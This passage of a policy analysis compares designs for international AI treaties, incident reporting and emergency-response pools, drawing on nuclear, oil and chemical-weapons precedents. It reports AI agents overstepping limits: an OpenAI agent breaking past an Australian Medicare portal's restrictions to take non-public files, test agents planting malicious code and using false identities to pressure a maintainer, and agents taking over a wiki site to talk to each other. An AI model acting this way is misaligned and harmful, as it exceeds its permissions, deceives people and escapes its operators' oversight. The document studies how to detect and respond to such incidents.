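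Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips to those countries, as in Belfield's plan.

Governments usually leave sanctions to each other, because each loses trade by joining in. Trager and colleagues would address this by making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate. Members would then have to coordinate to avoid punishing a country, rather than to punish it as they normally do.

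But customs officers would have trouble applying the import ban. A German car may contain software that an engineer wrote with a Chinese open-weight model, and nothing in the car would show it. The ban could work for AI services sold directly across a border, and for large suppliers that have to keep records. It would also hurt the importing country, and few countries could afford to stop buying from the United States or China. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

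### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress, possibly for decades. The draft goes far beyond a reporting regime, but it is unusually specific about enforcement.

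| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

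Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Nobody could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit quickly on legal, unmonitored hardware, because 16 H100s would need about five years at 40% utilisation.

But better algorithms would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years. They therefore also want to ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train, and admit that such a ban is controversial.

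A member that suspected another of breaking the rules would ask it for an explanation, due within five days. The coalition's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A government taking them would have to state its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a fairly small violation could trigger such actions, although they would have to be proportionate. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon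 that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The Council in the MIRI draft would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, though no member is known to have requested one. An American government that believed China was cheating would be left with protective actions against a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of such actions is believable against a small state, but hardly against the United States or China, the two states that matter most.

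Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the agreement soon. They write that there is "not yet political will" for it, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. They say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and call their numerical limits guesses. They propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as governments become more concerned. The early stages would look much like a reporting regime, and could be useful even if the later ones never came.

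### Reaching the companies

A treaty binds only states, so if a company files a false declaration, the secretariat can only complain to the company's government, which then has to act under its own law.

The EU has the clearest law for handling breaches. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for negligent or deliberate breaches, and for giving it incomplete or misleading information. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model, and fine the provider for refusing.

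The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Whether that is enough to deter it from hiding a run depends on the chance of being caught. If the company put that chance at 20%, the expected fine would be at most €120 million, which would not deter it if secrecy was worth more than that.

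These powers reach foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an international regime could rely on them to some extent. But they would do little about a model that an American or Chinese company used only internally.

A government can act much faster against one company. The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

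The government's order that Anthropic suspend access to two of its models was not a punishment for breaking a rule. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic obeyed the order, although it considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case.

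The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without consulting the public, as Lawfare explains, and Just Security notes that it has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

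- **A regulation on military intelligence** (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). It concerns users in a specific group of countries, including Russia and China. The order covered all foreign nationals and did not say what military use it was meant to prevent.
- **A provision of the Export Control Reform Act** (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

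Neither ground removes the earlier doubt about whether remote access is an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations count access as an export only if a company "releases" the technology or its source code to them, and someone who only gets answers from a model sees neither the weights nor the code. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review calls this argument weak because the same rules don't treat sharing finished software as a release, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

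Legal opinion is divided, but the later analysis is more sceptical. Before the letter became public, Lawfare wrote that the order's legal basis was at least superficially plausible. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said it was so poorly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access, according to Gizmodo. Harvard Law Review calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

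The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

A government can stop a company within a day, even on doubtful legal grounds, if the company would rather comply than fight. A treaty shouldn't count on companies complying, so each member should pass a law specifying which authority may suspend a training run or a model, on what evidence, and how the company can appeal. The secretariat would still need the member's government to use that law, and the US government, which opposes any global regulator, might not do so at a foreign body's request.

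### Referral to the Security Council

If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must enforce.

The nuclear enforcement process is slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. In those 15 months, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could have completed about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 and again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after the country tested a nuclear bomb.

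Slow pressure can still change a government's behaviour. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and most of the UN measures then ended. Enriching uranium takes years, though, which gave diplomats time they might not have under an AI agreement.

Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto sanctions. The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, are both permanent members, so a referral would be useless against either of them or against a close ally that either chose to protect. In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

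### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria's chemical weapons are a harder case, because the government largely escaped punishment even though inspectors established what had happened. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under international supervision. This was a success, but it owed a lot to the American threat and Russian pressure on Syria.

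The attacks continued. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 OPCW members, none of whom has a veto, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017.

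A year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did almost no harm to a government fighting for survival. Syria had still not fully accounted for its stockpile when that government fell in December 2024.

An AI agreement could copy the 2018 vote by letting a majority decide whether a member has broken the rules and excluding the accused from the vote. That would at least settle the facts. But suspending a member's voting rights is too weak a penalty for a false declaration, and stronger penalties, such as stopping chip shipments, need governments willing to accept the consequences.

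### Why an emergency pool is different

If a member of an emergency pool withholds help, the other members can deny it help later, without needing a court or sanctions committee. A refusal is also usually obvious within hours, whereas other members may never discover a secret training run.

Suppose the pool saves a member an average of $20 million a year, so that membership is worth $200 million over ten years. If the others would expel it for refusing a request, the member should agree to any request that costs less than that. A state with excellent engineers and plenty of chips might save only $2 million a year. Its membership would be worth $20 million over the same period, so it would have reason to refuse any request that costs more.

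The threat of exclusion therefore works best on the members with the least to contribute, and worst on the United States, whose servers a response team would most often need to reach. Other members could ask it for a deposit that it would forfeit if it refused access, but it could easily afford the loss. They would do better to offer it something it can't provide for itself, such as quick access to machines in their own countries when an attack on American hospitals comes from there.

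Denying help also hurts the members that deny it. Suppose an AI agent is spreading through the hospitals of a country that refused to help last year. If the other members do nothing, patients who had no part in that decision suffer, and the agent gains more machines from which to attack everyone else. Members would therefore probably help anyway, and a government that expects this has less to fear from refusing. The pool could instead respond to the emergency, charge the country the full cost afterwards, and exclude it only from non-urgent services, such as training and searches for software flaws.

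## Proposals that join reporting with emergency response

A body that both collected reports and sent help could use the reports to decide where to send a response team, and the prospect of help would give governments a reason to report. Governments have built two international regimes on roughly this plan, one for nuclear accidents and one for oil shortages.

### The nuclear accident conventions

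When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor the public. It admitted the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off that morning at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Five months later the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of a nuclear accident and one on assistance.

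The notification convention applies when an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too.

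Under the assistance convention, any member can ask the others for help, even if the accident began in another country. The others must say promptly whether they can help, but they may refuse. The country that asked directs the work on its own territory and generally shields the foreign helpers from lawsuits. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. The convention has most of the elements of an emergency pool, but it lacks shared money and reserved equipment.

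Countries have used it mainly for accidents with stray radioactive sources. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died, and Brazil got foreign specialists and equipment through the IAEA. In January 2002 Georgia asked for help after woodcutters found two strontium sources in a forest. The IAEA helped recover the sources and arrange hospital treatment abroad for two of the men.

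Notification has a worse record when a government would rather keep quiet. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Calculations based on wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no other country reported one. The levels outside Russia were too low to endanger anyone, so a government could argue that the duty to notify never applied.

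The weakness is that the country responsible for an accident decides whether it is serious enough to report. The same rule would work less well in an AI agreement, because Europe at least had monitoring stations, while an AI agent leaves its traces in server logs that the servers' owners may not check.

### Oil stocks and oil data

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut oil supplies. Members send it monthly figures on oil production, trade and stocks. They must also hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports, so the reported figures determine how much each country has to keep.

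Under the founding agreement, if the secretariat found that the group's supply had fallen by 7%, or was about to, members had to restrain consumption and share oil unless a large majority voted against it within days. This unusual rule meant that the measures would take effect if members delayed. But members did not use this system even in the oil shock of 1979, and they came to rely on a looser one, in which the governing board agrees on a joint release of stocks.

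Members of the International Energy Agency released emergency oil stocks together five times between 1991 and 2022. In 2005 they agreed to release oil four days after Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana. In 2011 they took about four months to respond to the loss of Libyan oil, partly because they had to judge whether other producers would fill the gap. The two largest releases came within about a month of each other in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and totaled 182.7 million barrels.

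For an AI pool, this suggests using automatic triggers only for cheap, reversible steps, such as sending experts, since governments are unlikely to commit their most valuable resources by formula. The oil stocks offer a closer model. Many members meet part of their obligation with "tickets", contracts that give them the right to buy oil stored elsewhere if there is a crisis. A right to requisition commercial chips would work in much the same way. It suits compute better than a stockpile because, unlike oil, unused chip time can't be saved for later.

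A pool could also base each member's contribution on the number of chips it declares. Based on Abecassis and colleagues' estimates for October 2025, a reserve of 500 chips would take about 390 from the United States, 80 from China and 30 from the rest of the G7. But members could then contribute less by declaring fewer chips. Splitting the cost according to national income, roughly as the UN does, would avoid giving them another reason to under-report.

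The IEA has trouble with members that miss its stock requirement and with countries outside it. Australia's stocks have been below the required 90 days since 2012, and the agency can do little more than point this out. China, the world's largest oil importer, is not a member because membership is open only to countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI pool without China or the United States would have a bigger gap than the IEA has without China.

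### What counts as an incident

Incident reports would connect a reporting regime to a pool of shared emergency capacity, since an authority that receives a report can act on it only if it has people to send. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, separates three activities. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event, and incident response is what people then do about that event.

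On 16 October 2026, the American standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI agent must have taken significant uninstructed actions that broke the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

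If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them, the guidance treats its actions as instructed rather than "uninstructed", so the event is not primarily a control incident. The same goes for a model with a deliberately planted back door. This distinction helps researchers because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has hijacked.

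It would make a poor trigger for emergency help, though, because investigators may need weeks to find out whether an outsider instructed the agent. They can settle that after the pool has dealt with the harm.

According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the guidance also has more advice for AI laboratories than for the organisations their agents break into. The article's author co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in selling to victims. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and puts the true number above 80. About half reached an outside party. At those rates, a secretariat would receive between 90 and 240 reports a year. A small team could read that many, since it is at most about one each working day.

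Each report needs enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the incident to use it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how people detected and contained it, the effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. The record should separate what investigators observed from their guesses about what the agent intended. The article opposes publishing everything, since an account of a working attack could help the next attacker.

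The same system should cover near misses. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity exercise and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. Other evaluators could still learn from it how to run such tests and avoid the same mistake.

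Press reports cannot replace mandatory reporting because they miss what companies find in private tests. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites data from an OECD monitor showing that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor collects its cases from the news, so part of the rise probably reflects more coverage.

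### The Medicare portal

The best documented case of slow reporting began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

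Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June, the US date of the break-in, to 10 September, when OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal. The break-in happened on 19 June in Australian time, so the interval was closer to 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order the documents that a minister later gave to parliament, which show how that time was spent.

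| Period in 2026, Australian dates | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not recorded the break-in, which it found in a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 15 September | The agency read the email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 5 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Albanese complained publicly about OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's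 own systems had missed the intrusion.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by 26 days, and a contact point staffed at night would have cut it by another one or two. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. California's law allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition would usually exclude an intrusion that injured nobody.

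The documents also show that the victim wanted secrecy. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Governments can find a breach embarrassing too, so a regime that relied on victims to report would also miss some cases.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists said that until the body exists, developers should keep such models cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight.

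Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*, a Turkish account of the letter, adds that governments would found the body together with AI and cybersecurity experts, and that companies would report containment failures to it, meaning failures to keep a model isolated while it runs. None of the accounts mentions a team for dealing with an agent that has already escaped, so the letter covers much of the reporting design but very little of the shared emergency capacity.

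One objection is that recent incidents were ordinary engineering failures. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, takes roughly this view and did not sign. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Ordinary failures strengthen the case for a registry, because engineers can fix them once they hear about them. A harder objection came from the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. If the EU thinks its own law is enough, it may not press for a new body.

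### What the other proposals would join

Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere proposed something similar at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted each country to have an authority that would respond to AI incidents within its borders. Tobin reports that these authorities would also register AI systems and agree on red lines and warning signs, such as a system that could copy itself or deceive its makers. An international body would coordinate the authorities.

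*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds a "conditional" treaty of its own. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The review also covers a framework convention from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which sorts AI models by risk instead of compute (FLOP).

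| Regime or proposal | What members or companies report | Who decides | What members pool | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions, 1986 | Accidents that could affect another country | The country with the accident, then the country that wants help | Lists of experts and equipment | A request for help |
| IEA, 1974 | Monthly oil data | Governing board | Oil stocks, which each member holds | A supply disruption |
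| IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | AI systems in each country | National authorities, with an international body to coordinate | Agreed red lines and warning signs | An incident, or a warning sign |
| CIGI convention, 2024 | Results of model evaluations | The member states | A joint AI laboratory | Risk above a "tolerable" level |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Evidence for audits, above a compute threshold | Network of safety institutes | The institutes' auditing work | An audit that finds unacceptable risk |
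| Scientists' letter, 2026 | Failures of containment | A new international body | Containment standards | A report, though no response follows automatically |

None of the four AI proposals, as these sources describe them, reserves people, chips or money for an emergency. The Venice statement comes closest, but each authority would respond only in its own country. The conditional treaty provides the strongest power, to be used before any harm occurs. A pause order can stop a developer from training a model further, but it can't remove an agent from a hospital's computers. CIGI's joint laboratory would take over models above the tolerable level of risk, while those with "unacceptable" risk would wait until adequate controls existed. The laboratory's chips and staff could help in a crisis if the founders planned for it. Under the proposals for Belfield's agency and the MIRI draft, a bad report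 would lead to penalties instead of help.

The framework from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, would put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European universities. A UN body could include almost every country where an agent might find a server, which the conditional treaty's network of institutes could not do at first. But the Security Council's members showed in September how widely they disagree, and a network of institutes that already work together could start sooner.

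The trigger is a weak point in both the conditional treaty and CIGI's convention because it depends on evaluations made before anything has gone wrong. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make these tests reliable and complete, and they quote the UK institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The review cites Righetti, who proposes designing tests whose results would plainly justify a pause, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Others cited in the review would require developers to show that their models are safe.

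Deciding when to act is easier for an emergency pool because it can wait for an incident. If an AI agent is found running on a server without the owner's permission, nobody has to extrapolate the danger from a test score. The drawback is that the pool starts work only when harm has begun or is imminent.

The proposals in the review also disagree about how much compute should bring a developer under the rules. Their thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the lowest in less than two days, so a small company's weekend experiment would count. A combined body could require incident reports without settling on a threshold, because an agent that breaks into a server should be reportable however much compute was used to train its model.

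### A combined design

The pieces fit together into one procedure, with time limits that founders could adjust.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine declaration | A developer files its large training runs, the models' fingerprints and a contact who can shut each model down at any hour | Developer, through its government | Before and after each run |
| Anomaly | Someone reports an incident or near miss | Developer, victim or outside researcher | For developers, 24 hours after discovery if an outsider is affected, otherwise 72 |
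| Inquiry | Staff compare the report with the declarations and ask developers to search their logs | Inquiry unit | 48 hours |
| Alert | Members at risk learn what to look for | Head of the secretariat | Immediately if the agent is still active |
| Response | Experts and chips go to the countries that ask, and providers isolate machines | Each host government | A few hours |

Suppose a developer's monitors show that an agent under test used a stolen password to enter an outside server. The developer pauses the agent and reports the event, replacing the password with a fingerprint. The next day a hospital group in another country reports strange logins. The inquiry unit finds that the fingerprints in the two reports match and consults the developer's declaration, which records where the model runs, whether its weights are open and whom to call.

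With that information, the response team knows whether it can stop every copy with one call to the developer or must clear the hospital's computers one at a time. Without the declaration, the team might need a day to find this out.

Most reports would end with the inquiry. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with possibly catastrophic results. The Medicare intrusion fell far short of that definition, and nobody would have needed to send a team. Under this design, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion on 13 August. If the agency had needed two days to confirm the flaw, the portal would have gone offline on about 15 August, a month earlier than it did.

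Some incidents will move too fast for any of these deadlines. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October guidance therefore recommends automatically shutting down the affected agent and pausing similar ones, while the company preserves the weights and logs. The international procedure would then begin, dealing with the machines the company doesn't control.

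After the emergency, the inquiry unit would recommend changes to the developer's precautions. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a similar role for a US government agency, which would use companies' reports to improve their security and safety procedures. An international unit could only recommend changes, so the developer's own government would have to require them.

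In return for reporting, a member would get alerts, searches for flaws in its own systems, and help with the response. The pool would pay for the response unless the company reported late, in which case the company would pay. Victims would get urgent help either way, for the same reasons that expulsion from a pool is a poor penalty. The Paris signatories have already committed in general terms to early warning, and these reporting deadlines would make that commitment more specific.

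### The reason to keep quiet

Combining reporting with emergency response gives the people who hold the facts more reason to withhold them, because a report can lead to an investigation and a shutdown order. This is a serious weakness that neither design has to the same degree alone.

Suppose a company finds that its agent broke into an outside server, and that admitting it would cost $20 million in lost customers and paused work. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that someone will find out, and then it loses the same $20 million and pays a fine. On average, silence costs:

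25% × ($20 million + fine)

Reporting is the cheaper choice only if the fine is above $60 million. Now suppose the new body can also have the model shut down temporarily, which costs the company another $30 million whether the company or someone else reports the incident. Reporting then costs the company $50 million, and the fine has to exceed $150 million, more than twice the earlier threshold, for reporting to remain cheaper.

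California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low here. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for any company with a turnover above $5 billion, if the Commission imposed the full amount. Raising the chance of discovery is more effective than raising the fine. If that chance were 50%, a fine above $50 million would be enough. If the chance were not raised but the pool paid $15 million of the cost for companies that reported on time, the fine would have to exceed $90 million.

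Outsiders are already finding some of these incidents. According to Gizmodo, four researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German wiki-style site and used it to communicate, and the company then promised a framework for disclosing such events. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six reports. The Medicare case wasn't among them, though the company had known about it for a month. Incidents affecting third parties are disclosed more slowly for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware, so the cases that outsiders most need to hear about can be the last to become public.

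Governments face the same temptation. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron coronavirus variant, and the country told the WHO. Within about two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Other countries could see that reporting a new variant might bring similar restrictions.

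The International Health Regulations partly address the problem of governments that don't report. They let the WHO act on reports from other sources, then ask the government concerned to reply within 24 hours. An AI secretariat should have the same right, so that a country or company can't stop an inquiry by staying silent. The secretariat could also reduce the disincentives to report in three ways, each with a drawback.

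**Confidential reporting.** Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and has received more than two million reports. The method would suit AI less well because there are far fewer frontier developers than pilots, so removing a company's name from a description of its newest agent would hide very little. Confidentiality also leaves other possible victims uninformed, so the secretariat would have to warn affected parties immediately and could delay publication only for everyone else. Companies may still push for tighter limits on sharing information. Tamindir, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to restrict what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered, weeks after joining a voluntary programme to admit them.

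**Protection for honest reporters.** The American aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI regime could also waive the fine for breaking its rules while leaving victims free to sue for damage. Some companies would then report every trivial event to protect themselves, and the staff would have to find the serious ones. A careless company could also report the same failure every month and never be fined, so the protection should lapse if the company doesn't fix the cause.

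An institution could have separate staff for inquiry and emergency response, because companies would speak more freely to people who can't order a shutdown. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine systems in other safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main decisions in designing a reporting system. Separate staff would cost more. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so two desks with two people each would need 20, compared with ten for a single desk. Separation can also delay the response if the two groups don't share information, as OpenAI's teams apparently failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. The founders would need to require inquiry staff to pass a report to the response staff as soon as it shows an agent active on machines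 its operator doesn't control.

These remedies would work best for near misses, because the company has little to fear from a visit and others can learn a lot from what happened. For serious incidents, reporting should be mandatory, and the secretariat should assume that some companies will still hide them.

### Which part should come first

There is a good case for setting up emergency response before reporting. A body that only collects reports of problems offers its members little, and Brazil and Georgia turned to the IAEA because they wanted help. A few willing countries could set up a roster of experts without the United States or China and test it within months. If the first serious emergency came next year, a list of engineers and their phone numbers would be more useful than an unfinished register. The countries would also learn what information responders need before asking companies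 to supply it.

There is a stronger case for starting with reporting than with the shared pool, if reporting covers incidents first and training runs later. Responders can't help a victim that doesn't know about an incident, and Australia didn't know about one for nearly three months. Reports would also show how large the pool should be. After a year, members would know whether cross-border incidents happened once a month or once a week, and whether anyone had needed borrowed chips. At present they would have to guess the pool's size, and a pool of the wrong size would be hard to defend in a budget.

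Incident reports also require less disclosure from the leading country than declarations do, because they reveal a past failure rather than the size and timing of the next model. The American guidance already calls for companies to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with two government offices, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for some incidents. A founding conference could start by making these reports compulsory for its members and setting up a contact for each country who can be reached day and night.

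The roster of responders should follow within the first year, before governments conclude that reporting brings them questions but no help. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions took effect only four months apart, the one on notification in October and the one on assistance the following February. Declarations of training runs can come later, since they need the most trust and the body can respond to many incidents without them. A reserve of chips can wait until the reports show a use for it.

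Setting up reporting before the emergency pool would be wrong if governments expected a disaster to happen before they could agree on what to report. It would also fail if companies refused to report until the pool existed. The conference could guard against that by adopting both agreements on the same day, as the IAEA's members did.
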